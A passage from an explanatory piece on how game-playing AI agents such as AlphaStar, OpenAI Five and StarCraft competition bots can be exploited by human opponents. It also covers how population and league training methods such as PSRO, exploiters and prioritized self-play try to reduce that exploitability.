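They then changed PSRO to increase this number. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains only against those it already beats or ties with, so that it gets better at what it is good at. Training each agent against those it loses to would make the population more uniform, because Rush, for example, would learn to be more like Greedy, which beats Safe. In two games about dividing limited resources, the modified algorithm outperformed both ordinary PSRO and self-play with the same amount of training. The comparison slightly disadvantaged self-play, which usually keeps only its last agent. When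 Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO in one of the two games, Colonel Blotto. According to *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), later variants often reward new policies directly for differing from existing ones.

Training against a population does not guarantee low exploitability in practice. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, trained a standard PSRO agent on the repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark with the 43 programs. It lost an average of 109 points per match, and 423 against its worst opponent, whereas random play would have lost almost nothing. They got much better results by having a language model write the policies as code, so the problem was probably in how each best response was trained.

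A population isn't always necessary, either. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms in more than 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, such as tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. PSRO, neural fictitious self-play and two other specialised methods did no better than ordinary self-play with well-tuned general-purpose algorithms, including PPO, one of the two used to train TStarBot1. The successful versions give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices fairly random and limit how far each update can move the policy. In the example, such a bonus would stop the bot from settling on Rush alone, which is where the cycle begins. The games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so this is strong evidence for games of that size.

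### Real games as spinning tops

The Rush, Greedy and Safe game is almost pure rock-paper-scissors, whereas in most games people play, practice also makes a player better against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, in which each agent has a rating and the higher rating wins, and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses balance out. An Elo rating can capture only the transitive part, which is small in this example. Safe averages 3.3 points above even against the three plans, Rush is even, and Greedy is 3.3 points below. Subtracting these ratings leaves a perfect cycle in which each plan has an advantage of 26.7 points over the next.

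Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the balance between the two parts changes with skill. They arranged a game's strategies by strength, with the strongest at the top, and used the width at each height to represent how many strategies there beat each other in cycles. They hypothesized that the shape resembles a spinning top, with few ways to play perfectly at the top, few ways to lose to everybody at the bottom, and many styles of similar strength in between, each with its own counters.

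To test this, they made about 1,000 players for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on a 4×4 board. The players searched ahead to different depths, and some tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from AlphaStar's training. For each game, they computed an equilibrium over all the players, grouped the players it used into the top cluster, and repeated the calculation with the rest until none were left. Larger clusters mean more non-transitivity. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest players.

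Games between people show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) drew on over a billion online games and found the most non-transitivity at ratings of around 1300 to 1700, the range that also had the most players. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of an agent for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, reports the same pattern in online games between people.

The wider the spinning top, the more opponents an agent needs to train against. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a simple learner that had to beat a limited population of earlier strategies on average. With a small population, it cycled through strategies without making progress, but above a certain population size it nearly always reached the strongest ones. An agent that starts with strong play, for instance by imitating good human players, should need fewer opponents than one that starts from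 random play and has to pass through the wide middle.

The evidence for a narrow top is weakest in the games where a bot most needs to mix strategies. All eight board games, as well as chess and xiangqi, are turn-based games of perfect information, where both players can see everything. Czarnecki and colleagues found no narrowing in Colonel Blotto, where players commit their forces simultaneously, or in a simplified form of poker. StarCraft II also has hidden information and simultaneous play, but the agents in that sample came from a process that trained new agents to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training more than the game. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that cycles in the AlphaStar data relate to strength differently from those in games such as Hex.

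A narrow top wouldn't rule out a specialist that beats one strong agent and loses to everyone else. The samples contained few players built to beat one particular agent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a training algorithm can find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents it was given.

### Habits and blind spots

A bot can lose to a prepared opponent because it chooses the same plan too often, which makes it predictable. In the example, the bot can already play both Greedy and Safe, so it can fix this by changing how often it plays each. Once it uses the equilibrium mix, a person gains nothing from knowing its tendencies.

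Now suppose the bot does use this mix, but never learned to shoot down flying units. A person finds a fourth plan, Air, which beats all three of the bot's plans 90 percent of the time. The bot wins 10 percent of its games whichever plan it picks, so changing the mix can't help. This is a blind spot, a situation the bot can't handle well however varied its plans are. The bot's exploitability was zero in the three-plan game, but it is at least 40 points in the game people can play. A calculation over a known population can't reveal this kind of weakness, and it can also make a useful plan look worthless. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. For example, someone who knew only Rush and Safe would see no reason to rush.

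Mixing strategies matters when players act simultaneously or can't see everything, because an opponent has to guess. Rudolph and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, any policy that always makes the same choice is as exploitable as possible. In StarCraft II, a player often has to choose an opening before a scout reaches the other base. Many games with hidden information require mixing, though not all do.

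In Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board and take turns, and chance plays no part. In principle, we could find a best move in every position by working backwards from the finished ones. A perfect player could publish all of these moves in advance and still never do worse than the value of the game. So when a strong Go program loses, as several have to adversaries trained against them, the cause is a blind spot, a position that the program misjudged. A habit can still make the blind spot easier to reach. If a frozen program always answers the same moves in the same way, a person who has beaten it once can win again by repeating the same moves. Choosing randomly among good moves would make this harder, but the program would still misjudge the position whenever someone steered the game there.

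## StarCraft and Dota 2 agents in matches and on public ladders

People are more likely to work out how to beat a frozen agent if they can play it more than once. The best-known matches between people and agents in StarCraft and Dota 2, a team game from Valve, varied widely in how much repeat play they allowed, so similar win rates can mean quite different things.

### Scripted bots against strong players

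Since 2010, researchers have run yearly tournaments in which bots play the first StarCraft against each other. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 contest between fourteen bots at the Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG). ZZZKBot came first, winning 81 percent of its games with a Zergling rush. It was a plain script that collected 200 minerals, spent them on a Spawning Pool, and attacked before most opponents had organised a defence.

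In-Suk Oh, one of the organisers and a former StarCraft II professional, then played most of the entrants. Oh stopped the rush easily, and ZZZKBot had no backup strategy. Tscmoo, the runner-up, was preparing flying units. Oh saw the buildings needed for them and got a counter ready, but the bot did not change its plan. Overkill, in third place, made the same kind of mistake.

Farooq and colleagues think the rush did so well because most bots could not change their plans during the tournament. If the rush beat such a bot once, it would probably win every later game against that bot, whereas a person would seldom lose to it twice. The standings also depended heavily on who else entered. ICEBot won the 2014 contest with 83 percent of its games. It returned in 2015 with only slight changes, won 54 percent and finished seventh.

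Farooq and colleagues don't say how many games Oh played against each bot. Oh could play as many as he or she wanted, but one may have been enough. An organiser would have already known about the rush, and a former professional can probably stop such an attack without any warning.

*Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger experiment, in which 15 novices, 15 intermediate players and 15 experts played against 18 leading bots from the tournaments of 2011 to 2015, including ZZZKBot. Each person played six different bots, one game each, so no one could learn a bot's habits from earlier games against it in the experiment. People won 237 of the 270 games, or 88 percent. Novices lost 25 of their 90 games, intermediate players lost seven, and experts lost one. Most of the experts complained that the bots stuck to their original plan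 even after scouting the opponent.

Kim and colleagues also had 15 of the bots play 9,450 games against each other, and compared the results with people's ratings of each bot's overall performance out of five. The correlation was 0.05, so a bot's win rate against other bots was almost unrelated to how good people thought it was. The bots had clearly improved over the years at beating each other, winning 74 percent of their games against bots from earlier years and 25 percent against bots from later ones. People's ratings did not show this improvement, and they were high for the early Skynet bots, which did very poorly in the new tournament.

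Those marks are opinions, however, and judging by the game results, the newer bots may have been slightly harder to beat. Six of the 18 bots dated from 2015, and about 45 percent of people's losses were to those six. But there were only 33 losses in all, so the difference could be chance.

### Song Byung-gu at Sejong University

At the end of October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul had the professional Song Byung-gu, who won the World Cyber Games in 2007, play four bots in a row: ZZZKBot, Tscmoo, Facebook's CherryPi and the university's own MJ Bot. Kim and Lee (2017) reported in *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft*, written for MIT Technology Review, that Song beat all four in a total of under 27 minutes. Tscmoo, the Norwegian bot, lost even though it was making 19,000 actions a minute at one point, while most professionals can't manage more than a few hundred.

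Song told Lee (2017), in The Korea Times article *AI still has long way to go*, that the bots had "structured and stereotyped" playing styles and made poor decisions in combat. According to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*, he also found some of their reactions "stunning" but thought the bots were too cautious.

Song played each bot only once, so he could not study any of them between games. The match is good evidence that these bots were far weaker than a top professional, but weak evidence that they lost because they were predictable. MJ Bot had already lost most of its practice games against twenty other people, and a player as strong as Song would probably have beaten it even if it had picked its plans at random.

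### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. Playing Protoss was a handicap for TLO, who normally plays Zerg, but MaNa was one of the strongest Protoss players in the world.

AlphaStar was a group of agents. DeepMind trained hundreds of them against each other, then drew the agents for the matches, without replacement, from the mixture that was hardest to exploit within the group. Korzekwa counts 11 agents over these ten games and a later one, so each game had a new agent. The agents also had different incentives in training, such as a reward for building more of a particular unit, so the next agent could well have a different plan. MaNa remarked that he had seen different strategies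 in almost every game.

Neither professional could therefore lose to an agent, work out what it did and play it again. Changing agents every game works much like a mixed strategy, though any single agent might still have been very predictable. MaNa's 5–0 loss to five different agents doesn't show how he would have done in five games against one of them.

AlphaStar also had physical advantages. It could see everything visible to its units, anywhere on the map, without moving a camera. Its average number of actions per minute was lower than MaNa's, but many of MaNa's actions were harmless repetitions, such as switching back and forth between groups of units. Korzekwa measured both sides' speed during fights and found that in every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it had at least one five-second burst of nearly 500 actions per minute or more. Professionals in tournament games usually peaked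 at 200 to 350 in combat. Precise control can win a fight that a poor plan would otherwise lose, so the ten wins may make AlphaStar's strategy look better than it was.

### MaNa's win in the live game

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced the ten wins and had MaNa play a new agent live. MaNa beat this agent, which had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and had trained for only seven days.

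MaNa beat AlphaStar by using a Warp Prism, a flying transport. He flew a few soldiers to AlphaStar's base and dropped them there. AlphaStar's army, which was on its way across the map, turned back to defend. MaNa then picked up his soldiers and flew out of reach, and when the army left again, he came back. Each trip delayed AlphaStar's army and gave MaNa time to build one strong enough to win the game. AlphaStar chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. A reader of Korzekwa's article pointed out in a comment that a single Phoenix, a flying fighter, could have destroyed it.

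MaNa played this agent only once, but he could repeat the manoeuvre within the game, and AlphaStar kept responding in much the same way. In a game that lasts ten minutes or more, a person may be able to find a mistake and exploit it several times without a rematch.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. One is the new camera, which prevented the agent from seeing everything at once, so it had to remember what was happening elsewhere. It also seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army. MaNa's manoeuvre is effective against an opponent with these weaknesses.

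DeepMind's internal ratings put the camera version almost level with the version that saw the whole map, which seems to count against this explanation. But those ratings come from games between agents. If no agent in training used a Warp Prism in this way, an agent that couldn't handle it would have lost no points. The ratings suggest that the camera did little harm in the kinds of games the agents played against each other, and MaNa's game may have been a different kind.

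Another explanation is that the agent hadn't trained for long enough. It had trained for about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, or about as long as those that beat TLO. In games between the two groups, the agents that later faced MaNa won 94 percent of the time, so the extra week made a large difference. But another week might not have taught the agent to deal with the Warp Prism, unless some training opponent used one in the same way.

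The remaining possibility is that AlphaStar had this flaw, or others as easy to exploit, all along. MaNa may not have found it in his first five games, when he faced a different agent each time and often lost to its superior unit control. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered more, but doesn't rule out this explanation.

Recordings from the public ladder, where DeepMind tested AlphaStar later in 2019, give this possibility some support. Korzekwa looked at games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, in which the agent sometimes trapped its own units with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck with a tactic that wasn't working. The agent's high ranking suggests that it had trained for several weeks. If so, too little training is a less convincing explanation for these mistakes. The camera could still be a cause, because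 the ladder agents had to use one too.

The agent in this game differed from the December agents in both its view of the map and its training, so one game can't show whether the camera was the main cause. The most direct test would have been for MaNa to try the same manoeuvre against the December agents. If they had also kept turning back, the camera couldn't have been the main cause. In any case, the weakness was in how the agent responded to the manoeuvre, so more varied openings wouldn't have removed it.

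### AlphaStar on the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder of Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who opted in. AlphaStar now had to use a camera in every game and could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds. DeepMind had a separate agent for each race. Vinyals and colleagues report that it tested frozen copies from three stages of training.

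| Version | Training after imitating human games | Ladder games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | none | 30 | average rating 3,699, above 84% of players |
| Mid | 27 days | 60 | within the top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | 30 more | above 99.8% of players |

The Final version of AlphaStar reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all in the Grandmaster league. About 180 of the roughly 90,000 active European players, or 0.2 percent, ranked higher. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts AlphaStar in the top 0.15 percent, which Vinyals and colleagues give as the average for the three races.

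These ratings work much like Elo ratings. Under the model that Blizzard supplied, a player with rating $r$ beats an opponent with rating $r'$ with probability

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r'}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To check their calculations, Vinyals and colleagues applied the same model to TLO's latest 200 games and got a rating of 6,334. By this formula, the Protoss agent would beat TLO in about 46 percent of games and the Zerg agent in about 19 percent. The estimates are rough, because thirty games against players of similar strength leave a margin of error of about 250 points in either direction. Still, AlphaStar no longer looked like an agent that would beat professionals ten times in a row.

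People on the ladder couldn't choose to play AlphaStar because the matchmaking system picked their opponents. AlphaStar also used anonymous accounts, so someone who met the same version twice by chance wouldn't know in advance that it was the same opponent, or even that it was a program.

DeepMind stopped testing the Mid version of AlphaStar when its anonymity was compromised after 50 games. The agent's rating was still rising, so there is no sign that people had already learned to beat it, but the test ended too early to show whether they would. For the Final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, partly to make AlphaStar harder to identify.

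Vinyals and colleagues write that they wanted to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly stable conditions, and that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The Conversation's *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield* describes AlphaStar's anonymity as a way to stop people from exploiting weaknesses found in earlier games.

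Players tried to identify AlphaStar anyway. One clue was that it never used control groups, shortcuts for selecting a set of units with one key, which almost everyone at that level uses. Korzekwa gives the example of Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games. Near the end of one game, Lowko noticed his opponent doing strange things, such as lifting buildings off the ground when the game was clearly lost. After winning, he found many more oddities in the recording, including the missing control groups. Players shared dozens of such recordings and could study them for weaknesses, but they couldn't request another game to test what they found.

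The ladder results also don't show how many different plans a frozen AlphaStar agent used. The Supervised version could build every unit in the game, and its play varied a lot between games. During later training, DeepMind often gave the main agents a build order taken from a human game and rewarded them for following it, which kept a range of strategies in use. DeepMind gave the agents no build order on the ladder, so each agent chose its own strategy.

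Vinyals and colleagues report that the units the agents built changed during training, and they take this as a sign of "a diverse strategic progression". But that variety was spread over 44 days of training, and a player who meets the Final version faces only the plans it still tends to use at the end. If those plans were few, the ladder rating would not have shown it.

### The one-against-one Dota 2 bot

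OpenAI instead invited people to find ways to beat its Dota 2 agents. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and makes it stronger by collecting gold to buy items. Groups of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base towards the other and attack any enemies they meet. Some tournaments include one-on-one games, and OpenAI built its first Dota 2 bot for these.

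The bot learned mostly through self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against professionals in August 2017, during the week of the game's world championship. It beat Blitz and CC&C 3–0, Arteezy 10–0, Sumail 6–0 and Dendi 2–0. Only Pajkatt won a game against the version prepared for him, losing 2–1.

Pajkatt won that game by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight it seemed to be winning, then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand. OpenAI let its bots buy only from a list of a few dozen sets of items, and the list didn't include a set with an early wand. OpenAI added that set and continued training.

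The professionals usually didn't face a fixed version of the bot, because OpenAI kept improving it daily. Sumail, a partial exception, lost six games to the newest version and called it unbeatable, then won two of three games against the previous day's version. That older version had been prepared for Arteezy, who had lost to it ten times. Sumail was the stronger one-against-one player, but three games aren't enough to tell whether he won for that reason, because he had learned from his six losses, or because the older bot was weaker.

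OpenAI then set up the bot at an event where people played more than 1,000 games and could try to win by any means they liked. They found three main methods:

- **Luring the creeps.** The player repeatedly got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared. Eventually, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map instead of fighting, and the bot lost its defensive tower.
- **Buying speed.** With two cheap items, an Orb of Venom and a Wind Lace, the player could move much faster than the bot at the start and kill it early. The player then had to use this lead to kill it once more.
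- **Striking first.** The player hit the bot with three to five damaging spells in quick succession at the very beginning. This took a lot of skill, but several strong players managed it.

The creep trick shows most clearly how a bot can beat professionals and still lose to an odd plan. The player could win without outfighting the bot, by creating a situation it would hardly ever have encountered in games against itself. Another player tried a different odd plan, distracting the bot with couriers (the animals that deliver items), but it failed.

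The event showed that the bot had weaknesses players could exploit, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1,000 games people won, so it's unclear how easily an ordinary player could do so. OpenAI thought it could fix each weakness as it had with the magic wand. For games between full teams, it expected too many strange situations to fix one at a time and wanted a system that could handle unfamiliar ones.

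### OpenAI Five and the open arena

OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system played against its latest version in 80 percent of its training games and against older versions in the rest. To prepare it for more varied situations, OpenAI randomized some training conditions, including the heroes and the items they bought. OpenAI also simplified the game slightly, limiting teams to 17 of the 117 heroes and removing a few items that let one player control several units.

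Early in training, OpenAI Five strongly favored large group fights over collecting resources, a strategy that often won the game in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided these fights, OpenAI Five fell behind and had no way to recover. Later versions still relied on group fights but backed off to gather resources when they were losing. More self-play seems to have reduced this predictable weakness, although OpenAI changed other parts of the system during the same months.

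In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to professional teams at the world championship, as OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* recounts. By April 2019, OpenAI had trained it with eight times as much computing power, and it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

Two games are weak evidence of whether a team could learn to beat OpenAI Five. When OpenAI (2019) announced the win, it acknowledged that its one-against-one bot had been exploitable and said it didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, it opened an online arena from 18 to 21 April, where anyone could play repeatedly, knowing that their opponent was the agent. OpenAI finished the training run on 22 April, so it may have updated the agent during the event, but four more days of training would have made little difference after ten months.

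OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that people left before the fighting had started. These games don't explain the high win rate, because without them OpenAI Five still won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 percent.

Repeat wins matter more here than the overall win rate, because a team that had found a reliable trick should have been able to use it again. GamesBeat reports that one team won ten games. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams, so at most four of them can have won more than once. GamesBeat's report that four teams won two games in a row fits these totals exactly, but its report that three teams won three games doesn't.

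The team with ten wins can't have just been lucky. The arena was open for 78 hours, so even if the team had played without a break and finished a game every half hour, it would have played only 156 games. At the average success rate of about 1 percent, it would have won one or two. The team was either much better than the others or had learned something about OpenAI Five that they hadn't. A run of losses followed by a run of wins would suggest that it had found a weakness.

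Whatever that team knew didn't spread far enough to change the overall result, even though thousands of teams were looking for a simple trick and could have shared one online within hours. The arena is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI Five had no weakness that ordinary teams could easily find and copy, unlike the one-against-one bot, which had several.

It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI Five would do against opponents who had studied it for a long time. The average team played just over two games. According to GamesBeat, people played against OpenAI Five for two and a half hours on average, and one person played for nearly 30 hours. Professional teams prepare for important opponents for much longer than that. OpenAI had already announced that it would retire OpenAI Five from competition, so nobody could spend the following months looking for a way to beat it.

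After the arena, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its training system. Berner and colleagues report that after two months, Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had won 99.4 percent of its games against the public. If we treat each team as a single player and take a 50 percent win rate as the game's value, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 48 points out of a possible 50. Rerun was a stronger player and had not trained to exploit OpenAI Five in particular, so its wins don't reveal a habit or a blind spot.

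## Experiments with leagues of varied opponents

OpenAI Five trained only against its own current and past versions. DeepMind gave AlphaStar other opponents as well, including exploiters, which learn to beat particular agents and don't have to be strong in general. DeepMind added copies of all these agents to a growing population called a league. If AlphaStar's main agent has a weakness, an exploiter may find it during training, before a person does.

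### The agents in AlphaStar's league

The league that produced the ladder agents had twelve learning agents: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. All of them started from networks that had learned to imitate human games. Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents for 44 days and periodically added a frozen copy of each to the league, where the others could keep playing against it. By the end, the league contained almost 900 frozen copies.

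DeepMind wanted to use the main agents, so they had to be able to handle any opponent. Each main agent added a copy of itself to the league every two billion training steps, or roughly twice a day, and never restarted training from scratch.

A main exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents. If it wins less than 20 percent of its games against them, it can practise against their older copies, because an agent that loses every game learns little. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70 percent of the time, or after four billion steps, it adds a copy of itself to the league and resets to the imitation network. Starting over gives it a chance to find a different weakness.

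A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no agent in the league can beat. It adds a copy of itself to the league when it wins more than 70 percent of its games against every stored opponent, or after two billion steps, and then has a one-in-four chance of starting over. No main exploiter trains against it, so its play can have serious weaknesses.

Exploiters can therefore be crude. The bot in the earlier example never learned to shoot down flying units, so an exploiter that builds a few flyers and does nothing else well will beat it. Once a copy of that exploiter is in the league, the main agent keeps meeting flyers until it learns to deal with them.

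A main agent plays 35 percent of its games against current main agents, which is ordinary self-play. It plays another 50 percent against copies from the whole league, facing the hardest opponents most often. The remaining 15 percent are against past main exploiters and against older main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, these games become self-play too.

### Playing more often against the opponents that win

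Fictitious self-play picks past opponents uniformly, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. DeepMind's prioritized version weights each opponent by how often the agent fails to win. Let $x_B$ be the agent's chance of beating opponent $B$. The probability of playing $B$ next is

$$P(B)=\frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates $C$, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones.

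Suppose the league has 100 opponents. The agent beats 99 of them 95 percent of the time and never beats the last one. With $p=2$, each of the 99 has a weight of $0.05^2=0.0025$, which adds up to 0.2475, and the unbeaten opponent has a weight of 1. The unbeaten opponent therefore gets $1/1.2475$, or about 80 percent, of the games. It would get 17 percent with $p=1$ and 1 percent under uniform sampling.

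This changes what the agent gains by fixing the weakness. Under uniform sampling, the agent already wins 94 percent of its games, and learning to win half of the time against the last opponent would add only half a point. Under the prioritized rule it wins just 19 percent, and the same improvement would add 40 points. The opponent's share then shrinks as the agent improves. It is about 50 percent when the agent wins half of their games, and back to 1 percent when the agent wins 95 percent of them. (In AlphaStar's league the rule governs only half of a main agent's games, so 80 percent here would mean about 40 percent of the total.)

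Vinyals and colleagues describe this as approximately maximizing the worst-case result instead of the average. The worst case here covers only the opponents stored in the league, whereas exploitability considers the worst case over every possible opponent.

Too many games against a far stronger opponent can also be a waste. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, DeepMind instead used the weight $x(1-x)$, which is largest for opponents that the agent beats half the time. In the example, the unbeaten opponent would get no games.

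Opponents that the agent always beats drop out of training under either rule, even if the developer put them there for variety. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a small league for a card game with chance and hidden information, tracked this over runs of 1.25 million games. Every run began with fixed opponents only, because the agent had not yet stored any copies of itself. In one run, the only fixed opponent chose its moves at random, and its share of the games fell below half after about 3 percent of training. In two runs with another training recipe, the fixed opponents' share fell below half after 34 and 40 percent of training. A list of varied opponents is thus weak evidence of how often the agent plays them. The program has a setting that reserves a minimum share of games for fixed opponents.

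### Human games as a source of plans

An exploiter can find a weakness only if it tries the right plan, and random exploration is unlikely to produce a complicated plan, just as it was unlikely to teach TStarBot1 to use Mutalisks. DeepMind addressed this problem by training the imitation networks on 971,000 recordings of games by players in the top 22 percent, so even an exploiter that has just been reset can carry out many human plans.

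The recordings also supplied the build orders that the main agents often got a reward for following. Each build order was part of a summary, $z$, which listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The reward for the build order depended on the edit distance between the agent's list and the player's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

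This counteracts the pressure towards a single best response. A bot that regularly gets a reward for following an economic opening keeps practising it even if rushing wins more often, and its opponents keep practising against it.

The third use was to penalize the agent throughout training whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. The agent could still move away from human play, but only where the extra wins outweighed the penalty.

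None of this guarantees that a frozen main agent will vary its plans when it plays without a $z$, which is how it played on the ladder. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) counted the units in AlphaStar's ladder recordings and found that its Zerg agent made only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. They warn that the sample may not be representative, and the same four units allow several different plans. Still, this looks like a fairly narrow style for an agent trained with so many human build orders. It did no visible harm on the ladder, where the Final version won five of its six games against Zerg players, but those players couldn't prepare for it.

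### What each part of the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of their system with ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. Repeating the full training would have taken too much compute, so they used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and ten billion steps, about 5 percent of a main agent's steps in the full run. Except in tests of the league itself, they trained only main agents, with half of the games in self-play and half under the prioritized rule.

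They rated each resulting agent by playing 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. Seventeen of these had learned to follow hand-picked human strategies, such as building flying units early. The other forty were early Protoss agents from the full league, half of them main agents and half league exploiters.

With no exploiters, the main agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters too raised it to 1,824. These ratings use a different scale from chess ratings. Vinyals and colleagues give two approximate formulas for converting rating differences into win rates. By these formulas, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning either 67 or 76 percent of games.

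They also compared whole leagues, using a measure called relative population performance. Each league plays the best mixture of its own agents, as in the equilibrium calculations above, and the measure is the expected win rate, $p^\top A q$, when the two mixtures meet. Suppose one league contains only Rush and Greedy from the earlier example, and the other only Rush and Safe. Both should then rush in 62.5 percent of games, which gives the first league a relative population performance of 38.75 percent. This is below half because none of its agents does well against both Rush and Safe.

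On this measure, the league with only main agents scored 6 percent, the one with main exploiters 35 percent, and the full league 62 percent. These scores are for a league that can choose a different agent for each game, not for a single frozen agent.

The exploiters clearly helped, but the tests may overstate how much. Twenty of the test agents were league exploiters, so a main agent trained with league exploiters had already practised against similar opponents. Exploiters also need their own hardware, so the full league presumably used several times as much computing power as a lone main agent.

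A second set of tests compared ways of choosing opponents when there are no exploiters.

| How the main agent's opponents were chosen | Elo | Lowest win rate against its past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| From past versions by the prioritized rule | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play against the latest version | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

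The last column is an average over the course of training. Self-play comes within 21 Elo points of the mixed method, or one or two games in a hundred. But at a typical moment in training, the self-play agent lost more than half of its games to some earlier version of itself, while the mixed agent won at least 71 percent of its games against every earlier version of itself. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see little reason to keep old opponents. Still, the forgetting was mild. An agent that cycled completely, like the one that went from Rush to Safe to Greedy, would lose far more heavily to one of its earlier versions.

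Human data made a larger difference than the exploiters. Without human data, the agent's rating was 149, below the 418 of the built-in AI's "very easy" level. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from imitation but then ignored the human games added only 84 points. Adding the penalty for playing differently from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the build-order rewards raised it to 1,540.

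The agent's rating dropped to 1,411 when DeepMind doubled the limit on how fast the agent could act, and to 1,392 when it removed the limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may spend more of its training learning to control units in combat and less finding different strategies.

In the full 44-day run, the main agents steadily improved against seventeen strategy-following agents that were not part of the league. The best mixture over the league gave most of its weight to recent agents, so old plans weren't coming back as they would in a cycle. The main exploiters became less successful, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But a main exploiter regularly restarts from the imitation network and has about a day to catch up with agents that have been training for weeks, so a lack of training time could also explain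 the decline.

Games against people suggest that AlphaStar still had weaknesses after league training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point to recordings of ladder games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. In this attack, a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons, which are normally defensive, next to the opponent's base. They add that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it tended to miss what its opponent was preparing.

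A cannon rush was also one of DeepMind's seventeen test strategies. AlphaStar did well on average against agents that followed such plans, but this evidently didn't protect it from people who used one. The Elo tests have the same limit, because they measure robustness to a fixed set of agents that had not trained against the agent being tested, while a person can watch recordings of its games and design a plan to beat it.

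### A smaller league that went back to rushing

Few organisations could afford to repeat DeepMind's experiment. At Tencent, Han and colleagues built a version of the league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Its learners processed data at about a thirtieth of the speed of DeepMind's, and it trained only on Zerg-versus-Zerg games on one map.

The copy kept improving, but its strategies became very limited. Han and colleagues repeated the run several times, and within a few days the main agent always settled on either a Zergling rush or an early Roach attack. TStarBot1 had the same kind of habit, but this time the agent had faced opponents meant to exploit such habits.

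Tencent's researchers blame weak exploiters. Giving each one as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt, and with fewer steps the exploiters were too weak to threaten a main agent that kept training. They also started from a weaker imitation network, which sometimes lost to Platinum players, whereas DeepMind's had reached the Diamond league. Games of Zerg against Zerg may also allow fewer strategies than games between different races.

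Han and colleagues then added new kinds of exploiter. One kind, called specific exploiters, started from six extra imitation networks, each trained further on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Because these agents had already learned the plan, they only had to get better at it.

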